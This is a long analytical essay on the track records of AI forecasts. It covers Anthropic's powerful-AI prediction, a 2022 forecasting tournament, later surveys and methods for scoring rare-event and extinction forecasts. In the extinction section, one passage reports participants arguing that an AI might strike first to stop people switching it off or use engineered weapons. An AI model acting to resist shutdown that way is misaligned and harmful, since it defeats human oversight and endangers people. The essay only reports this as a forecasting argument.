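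Later reports gave higher figures. In January 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. The same week Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*, reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. But The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* puts the company's own figure for May 2026 at just "more than 80%" of merged code. If the share had passed 90%, Anthropic would probably have said so. By this measure, the forecast most likely still hadn't come true eight months after its deadline. Greenblatt, who had expected it to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, may also have been a little too optimistic.

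The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it helps. Suppose a programmer who writes 100 lines a day by hand keeps doing so, but also has AI write 900 lines a day for small programs she would not otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of her code without having replaced any of her work. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the forecast, argues that something like this happened, and that AI may well write over 90% of all new code, much of it for software that nobody would otherwise have made. One of Greenblatt's readers objected that good companies merge only code that somebody has checked, so if AI writes 90% of merged code, the gain should be at least fourfold. Greenblatt guessed that it would be less than twofold.

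Greenblatt estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit" on this forecast. He read Amodei as giving a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. To beat him by that much, Greenblatt would have needed to give failure somewhat more than a 70% chance. However, he worked this out afterwards and hadn't published a probability of his own. Both did much better than anyone who expected AI to be writing a tenth of Anthropic's code in 2026.

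### What insiders can see

Amodei has seen AI systems that the public hasn't. In his January essay, he mentions watching five years of progress from inside Anthropic and seeing how the next few months of models were shaping up. Knowledge of unreleased models is valuable, but it covered only the first few months of the two-year period in his company's March 2025 forecast. For the rest, he relied on trends that outsiders could also study. In December 2026, with about seven months left, an insider's opinion should count for much more.

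If the unreleased models were strong evidence for powerful AI by early 2027, Amodei's colleagues should also have expected it by then. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic who expected it that early except Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, although he thought many employees expected it only somewhat later.

Patel recalls that in 2023 Amodei predicted that in three years AI systems would be hard to tell from an educated person in an hour's conversation, and Patel thinks he was right. But Patel had also assumed that such a system would automate a large part of office work, and it hadn't. Amodei's record is therefore better evidence about what AI will be able to do than about how much effect it will have.

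He also has commercial reasons to say that AI is advancing quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance the head of an AI company would predict powerful AI within two years if it were coming, and a 60% chance if it weren't. The prediction would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 4% to about 6%. Statements that go against his interest deserve more weight. In the interview with Patel, he said of the country of geniuses, "We don't have that now". He also estimated that AI programming tools sped up his company's work by only 15–20% in total, far less than the fourfold gain its staff claimed soon afterwards.

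Patel objected that programmers in METR's first trial felt faster when they were slower. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it could see the gain in every new model it launched. METR's later assessment of Anthropic partly supports him.

Patel also asked why a company that expected a "country of geniuses" so soon wasn't buying far more computing power. Amodei said that Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and that a company that ordered on the most optimistic assumption would go bankrupt if the revenue came even one year late. His caution is compatible with a 50% chance of powerful AI by 2028, though someone nearly certain of both the AI and the revenue would buy more.

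### What one outcome can show

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of powerful AI by July 2027 at 60%, and another puts it at 6%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.94/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the second forecaster. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to have the better method should then be about 70% confident in the second. If it does arrive, the ratio is 0.60/0.06, or 10 to 1 in favour of the first, and the same person should be about 91% confident in the first.

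The difference arises because the first forecaster gave a 40% chance of failure, so a failure would not be very surprising. The second called success very unlikely and would have much more to explain if it happened. After a failure, their Brier scores would be 0.36 and 0.004, which makes the second look about a hundred times better, but comparing two people this way on one event is misleading.

Anthropic never gave a probability, and the meaning of a failure depends heavily on which one we assume.

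| Probability we assume for Anthropic | Ratio in favour of the 6% forecaster if it fails | Ratio in favour of Anthropic if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 10 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 15 |

Anthropic has used both "we expect" and "could emerge" in its forecast. If the forecast fails, a critic can read the first phrase as 90% and call the failure damning, while a defender can read the second as 25% and dismiss it.

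More outcomes would provide stronger evidence. Four independent failures, each with a ratio of 2.4 to 1, would give a combined ratio of about 30 to 1. Amodei's forecast about code is a second outcome, but it depended on the same expectation of rapid progress, so we can't simply multiply the two ratios. Partly to get more outcomes to check, Greenblatt asked Anthropic for forecasts three to twelve months ahead. He promised to praise AI executives who made them, even though some of the forecasts would turn out wrong.

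A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how far off a forecaster was. In October 2025, Greenblatt's median date for AI that could do all the research engineering at the leading company was early 2032. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2028, Amodei will have been wrong about 2027 but closer than Greenblatt to the true date.

### The position in December 2026

Anthropic's announcement was still on its website in late November 2026, but companies rarely take down old announcements, so this is little evidence of what the company now expects. In mid-2026 Amodei wrote that the risks of AI were "clearly here" and called for binding regulation. That is also weak evidence, because AI can be dangerous well before it amounts to a country of geniuses.

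Progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected. The trend he relied on would have reached a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours in May. Greenblatt halves METR's horizons to estimate how much work AI can do inside an AI company, so this measurement corresponds to at least a day's work, the fast path's milestone for March. The June milestone, two weeks of work, would correspond to a horizon of about 160 hours on METR's tasks, which is longer than METR can measure.

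METR's October estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed is an even bigger surprise. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that doubling would require engineers to work more than ten times as fast, an outcome he had given a 15% chance. However, METR's estimate is rough, and some of the acceleration may have other causes.

The fast path also requires AI to be doing practically all research engineering by December. In the autumn, Anthropic's employees were still reporting how much AI helped them, so they evidently still had engineering to do. METR's assessment ended two months before the December deadline, so it can't show whether the company has reached that milestone since.

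In 2025 Redwood Research published Greenblatt's plan for such a mixed result. He wrote that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the path, he would move his own dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later. Even if AI had kept up with the path through June 2026, he would have raised his probability from 6% to only about 15%, a likelihood ratio of 2.8.

The forecast's deadline is July 2027. The public may not learn until later whether it came true, because a company could build powerful AI and at first use it only for its own research.

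## The 2022 tournament that underestimated AI progress

Anthropic's forecast will provide one outcome to score, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had provided 38 by the middle of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Participants answered questions about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were about the distant future, and others would resolve within three years. The institute wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether those who forecast the near future well held particular views about the far future.

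### How the tournament worked

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. Few of the experts specialised in AI. Only nine of these specialists gave a date for advanced AI, and only five gave a forecast on another AI question.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with a group of experts, and after further debate everyone submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

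The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy. They couldn't check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so on the long-range questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought, but it can't correct a mistake that all the forecasters share.

Each team also wrote down its main arguments. Participants who expected slow progress said that larger models might stop improving, that companies might run out of training data, and that the last steps might be the hardest. They also pointed out that earlier forecasters of advanced AI, such as Ray Kurzweil, had made failed predictions. Others replied that recent progress was impressive, and were told they were giving the last few years too much weight.

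### Four results on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are known. Four of those 38 were about tests of AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
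| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected less than AI achieved, and the superforecasters were further off on every test.

The percentages need some interpretation because participants weren't asked yes-or-no questions about the first three tests. On MATH and MMLU, for example, they gave a range of possible scores for 2024, including a middle estimate and a score they thought AI had only a 5% chance of beating. The institute doesn't explain in its summary how it turned these ranges into single probabilities. The natural way is to take the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. A calibrated forecaster would then get a figure below 10% on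 about one question in ten and below 50% on about half. If the institute instead used the chance of a score in a narrow band around the real one, low figures would be weaker evidence of poor forecasting, because even a good forecast spreads its probability over many bands.

### Four surprises or one

The four superforecaster figures multiply to about 3 in 100,000. If the results were independent, this is the probability that the superforecasters gave to all four happening. It exaggerates how badly they did, because even four figures of 50%, which would be exactly average for a calibrated forecaster, multiply to only 6%.

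A fairer question is how often a calibrated forecaster would get a product this low. If the figures are chances of doing at least as well as AI did, and the four questions are independent, the probability of a product of x or less is

x · (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = −ln x

For the superforecasters this gives about 0.8%. The experts' probabilities multiply to about 2 in 1,000, and a calibrated forecaster would get a product that low about 13% of the time. So even if we treat the four tests as independent, the experts' misses are unremarkable, while the superforecasters' misses are hard to explain as bad luck.

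But the tests were not independent. The progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY came from language models, often the same one. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, found in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that as of June 2023, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU and a version of GPT-4 with extra training held the record on MATH. A forecaster who failed to foresee GPT-4 would have been wrong about both.

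Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought there was a 10% chance of a boom in language models. She thought each of the four results had a 60% chance if the boom came and a 3% chance if it didn't. Her overall forecast for each result should then be about 9%, close to the superforecasters' average. If the results were independent, all four would happen about 6 times in 100,000. In her model they happen together 1.3% of the time, more than 200 times as often, because a single boom would make all of them likely. If all four happened, she would have been surprised once, by a boom she had given a 10% chance.

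These results alone therefore can't prove that the superforecasters were miscalibrated. Asking what they could have known at the time is more useful, as it was for the forecasts of coronavirus cases in 2020.

In 2021 Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict AI's scores on MATH and other tests. They expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but it was 50.3%. A participant in the 2022 tournament cited this result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Yet in the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH in 2024. They had missed the news of Minerva, the model that had just raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Steinhardt allows that some of them may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

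By August 2023 it was fairly clear that the forecasts were still too low. The crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus then gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH result would exceed the score to which the superforecasters had given a 5% chance, and a 50% chance of the same for MMLU. For the scores to which the experts had given a 5% chance, the crowd's figures were 15% and 30%, so the experts had also been too confident that AI would not score that high.

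A forecaster could do better with what people knew in 2022. In July of that year, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result was slightly below his middle estimate, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his middle estimate. For 2024, his middle estimate on MATH was almost the same as the experts', at about 80%, but he gave a very high score a greater probability. He thinks this was because he had practised calibration, while most beginners make their ranges too narrow. However, he was judging himself on two questions whose results share a cause.

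### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

The Olympiad forecast is the easiest to score, because we can treat it as a yes-or-no question about a gold medal by July 2025.

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The experts scored better under both rules but still did very badly. The two groups' Brier scores are nearly equal, but their log scores differ by 1.32. That difference is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7 in favour of the experts. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally should now think it 79% likely that the experts had the better method for this question.

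If AI had failed to win gold, the ratio would have been 0.977/0.914, or 1.07 in favour of the superforecasters. About twenty such failures, on independent questions, would offset this one success.

### Technology that disappointed

Unlike with AI, both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much (0.32 million tonnes) and the experts 60 times as much (0.60 million tonnes).

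The experts expected more of both technologies than the superforecasters did, and were closer to the truth about AI but further from it about climate. The climate results suggest that the experts may have done better on AI because people who work on a technology tend to expect more of it, which happened to be right for AI, rather than because they know their own subject better than generalists do. Over all 38 questions, the accuracy of the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

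The participants forecast well compared with educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant when the institute asked them the same questions. A person with that score would rank about 97th out of 100 participants.

Still, individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. On such questions, "nothing ever happens" is hard to beat. But the same rule, taken literally, gives an Olympiad gold medal no chance. We can learn little from an average over 38 mostly quiet questions about how a method handles the few on which something large happens.

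Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. Taking medians also can't remove a shared error, such as underestimating AI progress.

### Forecasts for 2025

The next large set of scored forecasts came from an online survey in late 2024 and early 2025, in which 421 people predicted what AI would do by the end of 2025. Their expectations were very different from those of the earlier forecasters. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the accuracy of their forecasts.

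| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
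| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On benchmarks, these forecasters did much better than the tournament's participants. They were nearly exact on two and too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified, discussed earlier. But soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and some respondents knew this when they answered. The forecasters were also predicting one year ahead instead of two or three, and they had chosen to take part in a survey advertised to readers of an AI newsletter. For these reasons, we can't conclude that forecasters in general had learned from 2022.

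Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some of those who explained their forecasts had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with weapons such as pathogens. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, mostly because of the 30% forecast. Many forecasters had argued that AI would not invent truly new kinds of weapon. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but the rating could also rise if AI gave beginners meaningful help, and it did.

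The most striking error was in the revenue forecasts. Part of it came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The three companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have taken it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. So even with the correct starting figure, people who were unusually excited about AI would have forecast far too little revenue.

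The results didn't favour either side of the argument about when AI will match people at everything. Respondents who expected this by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were about as accurate overall.

### One forecaster's errors

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of the brain's computing power and future growth appeared earlier, came third in the same survey. She graded her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's score jumped about a week after she answered. She had predicted about $17 billion in revenue, a little over half the actual figure.

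She first thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, when it asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth factor, so the misreading made no difference. Multiplying $6.4 billion by her factor of about 3.8 gives $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

Cotra noticed that her errors reversed the usual pattern, in which people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. One person's errors in one year are weak evidence, but the survey's median respondent was also much further off on revenue than on most benchmarks.

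She then published forecasts for the end of 2026. Her medians were $110 billion of combined annualised revenue and a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. The time horizon forecast may never resolve properly, because it is above METR's 16-hour limit. She also named ten tasks, such as organising a child's birthday party or a wedding for a hundred guests. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the first five and about a 20% chance for each of the rest, so she should get about eight right if she is calibrated.

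Her forecasts of extreme outcomes will be harder to score than her forecasts for the ten tasks, and will provide less evidence about her judgement. She gave a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the end of 2026, 5% to AI that outperforms the best expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could survive without people, and 0.5% to an irreversible loss of control over AI. If the first doesn't happen, someone who gave it 1% would gain a likelihood ratio over her of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The other three mostly depend on the first, so they would add almost no further evidence.

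*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more tournaments on milestones six months to two years away, partly to find out which early signs predict later progress. Such a tournament would need something close to Cotra's mix of trends, tasks and extreme outcomes.

### A five-year forecast overtaken in weeks

The most recent large set of expert forecasts underestimated AI progress again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which scientists, economists, company leaders and superforecasters regularly answer new questions. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast AI's best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the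 end of 2030. Soon afterwards, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%.

A reader pointed out that the test set had only fifteen hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three. By this count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to those AI could already solve. A score of 33% on fifteen problems is also very imprecise. A model that solves only 20% of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in six.

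However, the panel was forecasting the best score any model would get on any version of the test. The top score on a small test is usually too high, like the highest of the ten growth forecasts earlier, and a forecaster should allow for this. The objection is a good reason to doubt that AI made five years' progress in a few weeks, but it doesn't make the forecast any more accurate.

The panel's members also disagreed widely. A quarter of its superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The median doesn't show their views, although theirs are the forecasts to pay attention to if the quick result turns out to be part of a trend.

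### When a forecaster distrusts its own sums

AI systems that make forecasts can be similarly cautious. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 that was asked whether New Yorkers would cast more than 1.3 million votes in the 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that the final vote was usually 1.22 times as large, which implies 1.34 million votes. It then called this ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted.

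The agent was right that the ratio was uncertain, and 1.34 million is only just above the threshold. But uncertainty in both directions is a reason to give a little over 50%, and the agent had no argument for going as low as 25%. Schwarz works for FutureSearch, which sells forecasting tools, and found this case in an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. Anyone who searches among the worst forecasts will find some that were too timid, and Schwarz calls the examples rare, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

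### Benchmarks, money and growth

An older tournament gives some support to the usual view that AI's benchmark scores improve faster than its wider effects grow. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, very slightly, economic measures such as the value of technology companies. These opposite errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall. Prieto doubts that some of the questions had much to do with AI, since several concerned supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations. Most of the questions also resolved before the release of ChatGPT or very soon after it.

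Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated how much the most expensive AI training run would cost in 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives a median of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts, while Epoch AI estimated that a company had already spent $60 million in 2023. The superforecasters expected this spending to grow by at most 11% a year, which would take more than six years to double it. Epoch AI's lowest growth rate was 34% a year, which would double it in under two and a half years.

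The prior about benchmarks is the one that clearly failed. In 2022 many forecasters treated a test on which AI had just improved enormously like a slow-moving quantity such as the price of hydrogen. The 2025 survey shows that people could avoid this mistake by taking the recent trend seriously, but many on the expert panel still made it at the end of that year.

Cautious forecasts of AI's effects were too low on revenue but right about public concern, which hardly rose. However, revenue shows only that customers will pay for AI, not that they produce much more with it, and most of the executives in the survey mentioned earlier reported no effect on their firms' productivity.

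On economic growth, this caution hasn't faced a test at all. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. We can work out how far the surprise about benchmarks should have moved that number. The superforecasters had given the AI results a probability of about 10%, if we treat them as one event. By Bayes' rule,

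new probability = 3% × (probability of the results if such growth is coming) / 10%

If every future with such growth included rapid progress by 2025, the 3% would rise to 30%. But the growth could begin in 2080 after decades of slow progress. If only one in five futures with such growth included progress as fast as we have seen by 2025, the 3% would rise to 6%. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the benchmarks and still have good reason to think such growth unlikely.

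The 3% is not very reliable, though. The same superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070, which can't be more likely than the same growth by 2100. The experts were even less consistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The 2070 question called such growth "transformative AI", while the 2100 question mentioned only output. The name alone seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

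The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. Some concern economic effects, such as the share of people in rich countries who work or look for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

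## Estimates of human extinction from AI

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little of AI, and they also thought it very unlikely that AI would kill everyone. Their median probability of human extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38%. The median among the experts on AI was 3%, about eight times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute, which counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction, took these figures from 88 superforecasters and 29 experts. (The published totals of superforecasters and experts for the whole tournament are therefore probably swapped.)

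Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because people would defend themselves and millions live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or new kinds of weapons, might strike first to stop people from switching it off, and would need to succeed only once.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only a small part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which is still six times as high. These answers also limit how much the benchmark results should matter. Even if rapid progress had convinced the superforecasters that AGI would certainly arrive by 2070, their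 median would have been only about 1%. (AGI by 2030 might worry them more, since people would have less time to prepare for it.)

### Four months of argument

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a tournament whose organisers hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce good estimates that both groups could accept. The plan failed, and hardly anyone changed their mind, although the organisers paid people for persuading others.

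Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no outcome is likely to embarrass them. They point out that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. However, people reasoning well would make the same forecasts if they expected the danger to come from much more capable AI.

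Participants also blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls that replies to his forecasts took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. His team had about a dozen members, most of them under anonymous usernames.

The experts may not have been typical of their field either. About half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. The 3% is therefore the median of a small group whose members probably worried about AI more than most of their colleagues did.

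Track records so far don't settle the matter either. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, it found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. A real connection could easily have gone undetected, because the tournament's groups were almost equally accurate and 38 questions measure one person's skill only roughly.

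### How many quiet outcomes it would take

The outcome will do little to show which group forecast better. If AI causes extinction, the likelihood ratio will be about 8 to 1 in favour of the experts, but no one will be alive to calculate it. If humanity survives to 2101, the ratio will be only 1.03 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters, who gave survival a probability of 0.9962 against the experts' 0.97. Someone who had given the two groups equal weight would then give the superforecasters a weight of 50.7%. The Brier scores would be 0.0009 for the experts and 0.00001 for the superforecasters, a difference of less than 0.001.

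A forecaster could instead be tested on other rare events. Suppose that one person gives each of n independent events a probability p, another gives each a lower probability q, and none of the events happens. The likelihood ratio in favour of the second person is

((1 − q) / (1 − p))^n

To reach 20 to 1, we need n = ln 20 / ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| The two forecasts | Independent non-events needed for 20 to 1 |
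|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% | about 112 |
| 1% and 1 in a million | about 300 |
| 0.02% and 0.0001% | about 15,000 |

The last row gives the tournament's median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2030. The experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters', but both are so small that even thousands of outcomes in which the predicted event didn't happen would barely help show which is more accurate. This is because, when an event doesn't happen, the difference between the two probabilities matters much more than their ratio.

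The 112 questions would be conclusive only if none of the events they cover happened. The ratio would then be about 20 to 1 in favour of the lower forecasts. One event would reduce it to 2.4 to 1, and two would make it 3.3 to 1 in favour of the higher forecasts. The questions would also have to be independent, and the tournament's four AI benchmarks were not.

A perfect score on questions about other small risks would be useful only if people who exaggerate those risks also exaggerate the risk of extinction from AI. There is some evidence that they do. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for diseases and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from a general tendency to see the world as dangerous or safe. But that tendency doesn't explain why the two groups were much further apart on AI than on nuclear war.

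The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more pessimistic about such tests. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better average score.

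That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the two people forecast different events, in which case luck affects each score separately and hides the small difference in skill. If both people answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever their forecasts agree, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough to detect the difference under either scoring rule. Only about 1,000 of these concern events with a true probability below 1%, and an organiser could ask just those. Collecting a thousand such questions with known outcomes is hard, but researchers could do it over some years in fields such as weather, finance and disease.

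### Judging forecasters by disasters

Forecasts are often evaluated in public only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that this practice can discredit even the most skilful forecaster. In a simple example, a thousand towns each have a 1% chance of a flood this year, and ten of them flood. One forecaster said 1% for every town and another said 90%. On the ten flooded towns alone, their average Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.01, so the second forecaster looks better, because lower scores are better. Over all thousand towns, the scores are 0.01 and 0.80.

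*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate risks if people check their forecasts only after disasters, because nobody will look at the false alarms. The same paper shows that this kind of checking makes even honest forecasters look bad. For example, a shop that reviews its forecasts only on days when the strawberries sold out by noon will always find that it underestimated demand, because demand was unusually high on those days.

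An evaluator can avoid selection bias by choosing the cases before the outcomes are known, for instance by including every event to which either forecaster gave more than 1%. The superforecasters' 3% for coronavirus cases in early 2020 became a standard example only because the pandemic happened. To judge their caution fairly, we would also have to count the alarming events to which they gave 3% and which didn't happen.

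Scoring of human extinction forecasts is biased toward low probabilities. People can score these forecasts only if humanity survives, so whoever gave the lowest probability will always get the best score.

### Good averages and bad tails

A forecaster can also do well on average and badly on the few cases that matter most. Hannaoui's *A Primer on Tail Calibration* gives an invented example of two people who each forecast a range for American mortgage defaults in each of 24 months around the 2008 financial crisis. The first person's ranges contain the true figure about 83% of the time and the second's about 80%, so the first seems slightly better. But the first person's misses include the four months of acute crisis, when a bank most needed a good forecast.

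Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem. Hannaoui cites a proof that, under any such rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score as close as we like to the best possible one. Such a forecast can be made by mixing the correct distribution with a tiny share of one that has a much heavier tail. For instance, a forecaster might give a one-in-a-million chance of economic growth above 1,000% next year when the true chance is one in a trillion. Her estimate is a million times too high, but her expected score is almost the same as if she had given the true chance.

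One remedy is to test the tail separately. A forecast is tail calibrated if it gets right both how often a quantity exceeds a very high threshold and by how much. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability distribution for the highest water level in each of 1,000 rivers, and we set the threshold at 5 metres. To check the frequency, we add up the probabilities she gave to levels above 5 metres. If they add up to 20 but 30 rivers exceed 5 metres, the ratio of actual to expected cases is 1.5, and she has underestimated how often such floods occur.

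For the second check, we look only at the rivers that went above the threshold and calculate

Z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Here t is the threshold, y is the level the river reached, and F is the probability she gave to a given level or a lower one. If she gave a 4% chance of more than 5 metres and a 1% chance of more than 6, and the river reaches 6 metres, Z is (0.99 − 0.96)/0.04, or 0.75. This means she expected three quarters of floods above 5 metres to stay below 6. If her tail probabilities are right, the values of Z will be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most of them are near 1, the floods were worse than she expected.

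*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) includes examples of forecasts that are calibrated overall but not in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that forecasts can also be calibrated in the tail but not overall. It proposes adding a penalty for poor tail calibration to the score that a forecasting model is trained to minimise.

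These checks need a lot of data. If only 1% of outcomes exceed the threshold, 1,000 forecasts provide about ten useful cases, and a higher threshold leaves fewer. Hannaoui suggests pooling observations from many places, as one can for weekly hospital admissions for flu. Researchers can't do this for human extinction, which has never happened and can happen only once. They could check whether someone's forecasts of flu, floods or AI companies' revenue give accurate probabilities for extreme outcomes, but they would again have to assume that the skill transfers to extinction.

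### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people may forecast extinction as an academic exercise, but think governments should ignore the results. They argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that forecasters can justify a probability only by citing how often similar events have happened, a well-tested theory, or their own record of past forecasts.

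They think all three fail here. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will control it. Researchers have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these provides much evidence about superintelligent AI. A good record in forecasting elections also wouldn't make us believe someone who predicts that aliens will land within a year.

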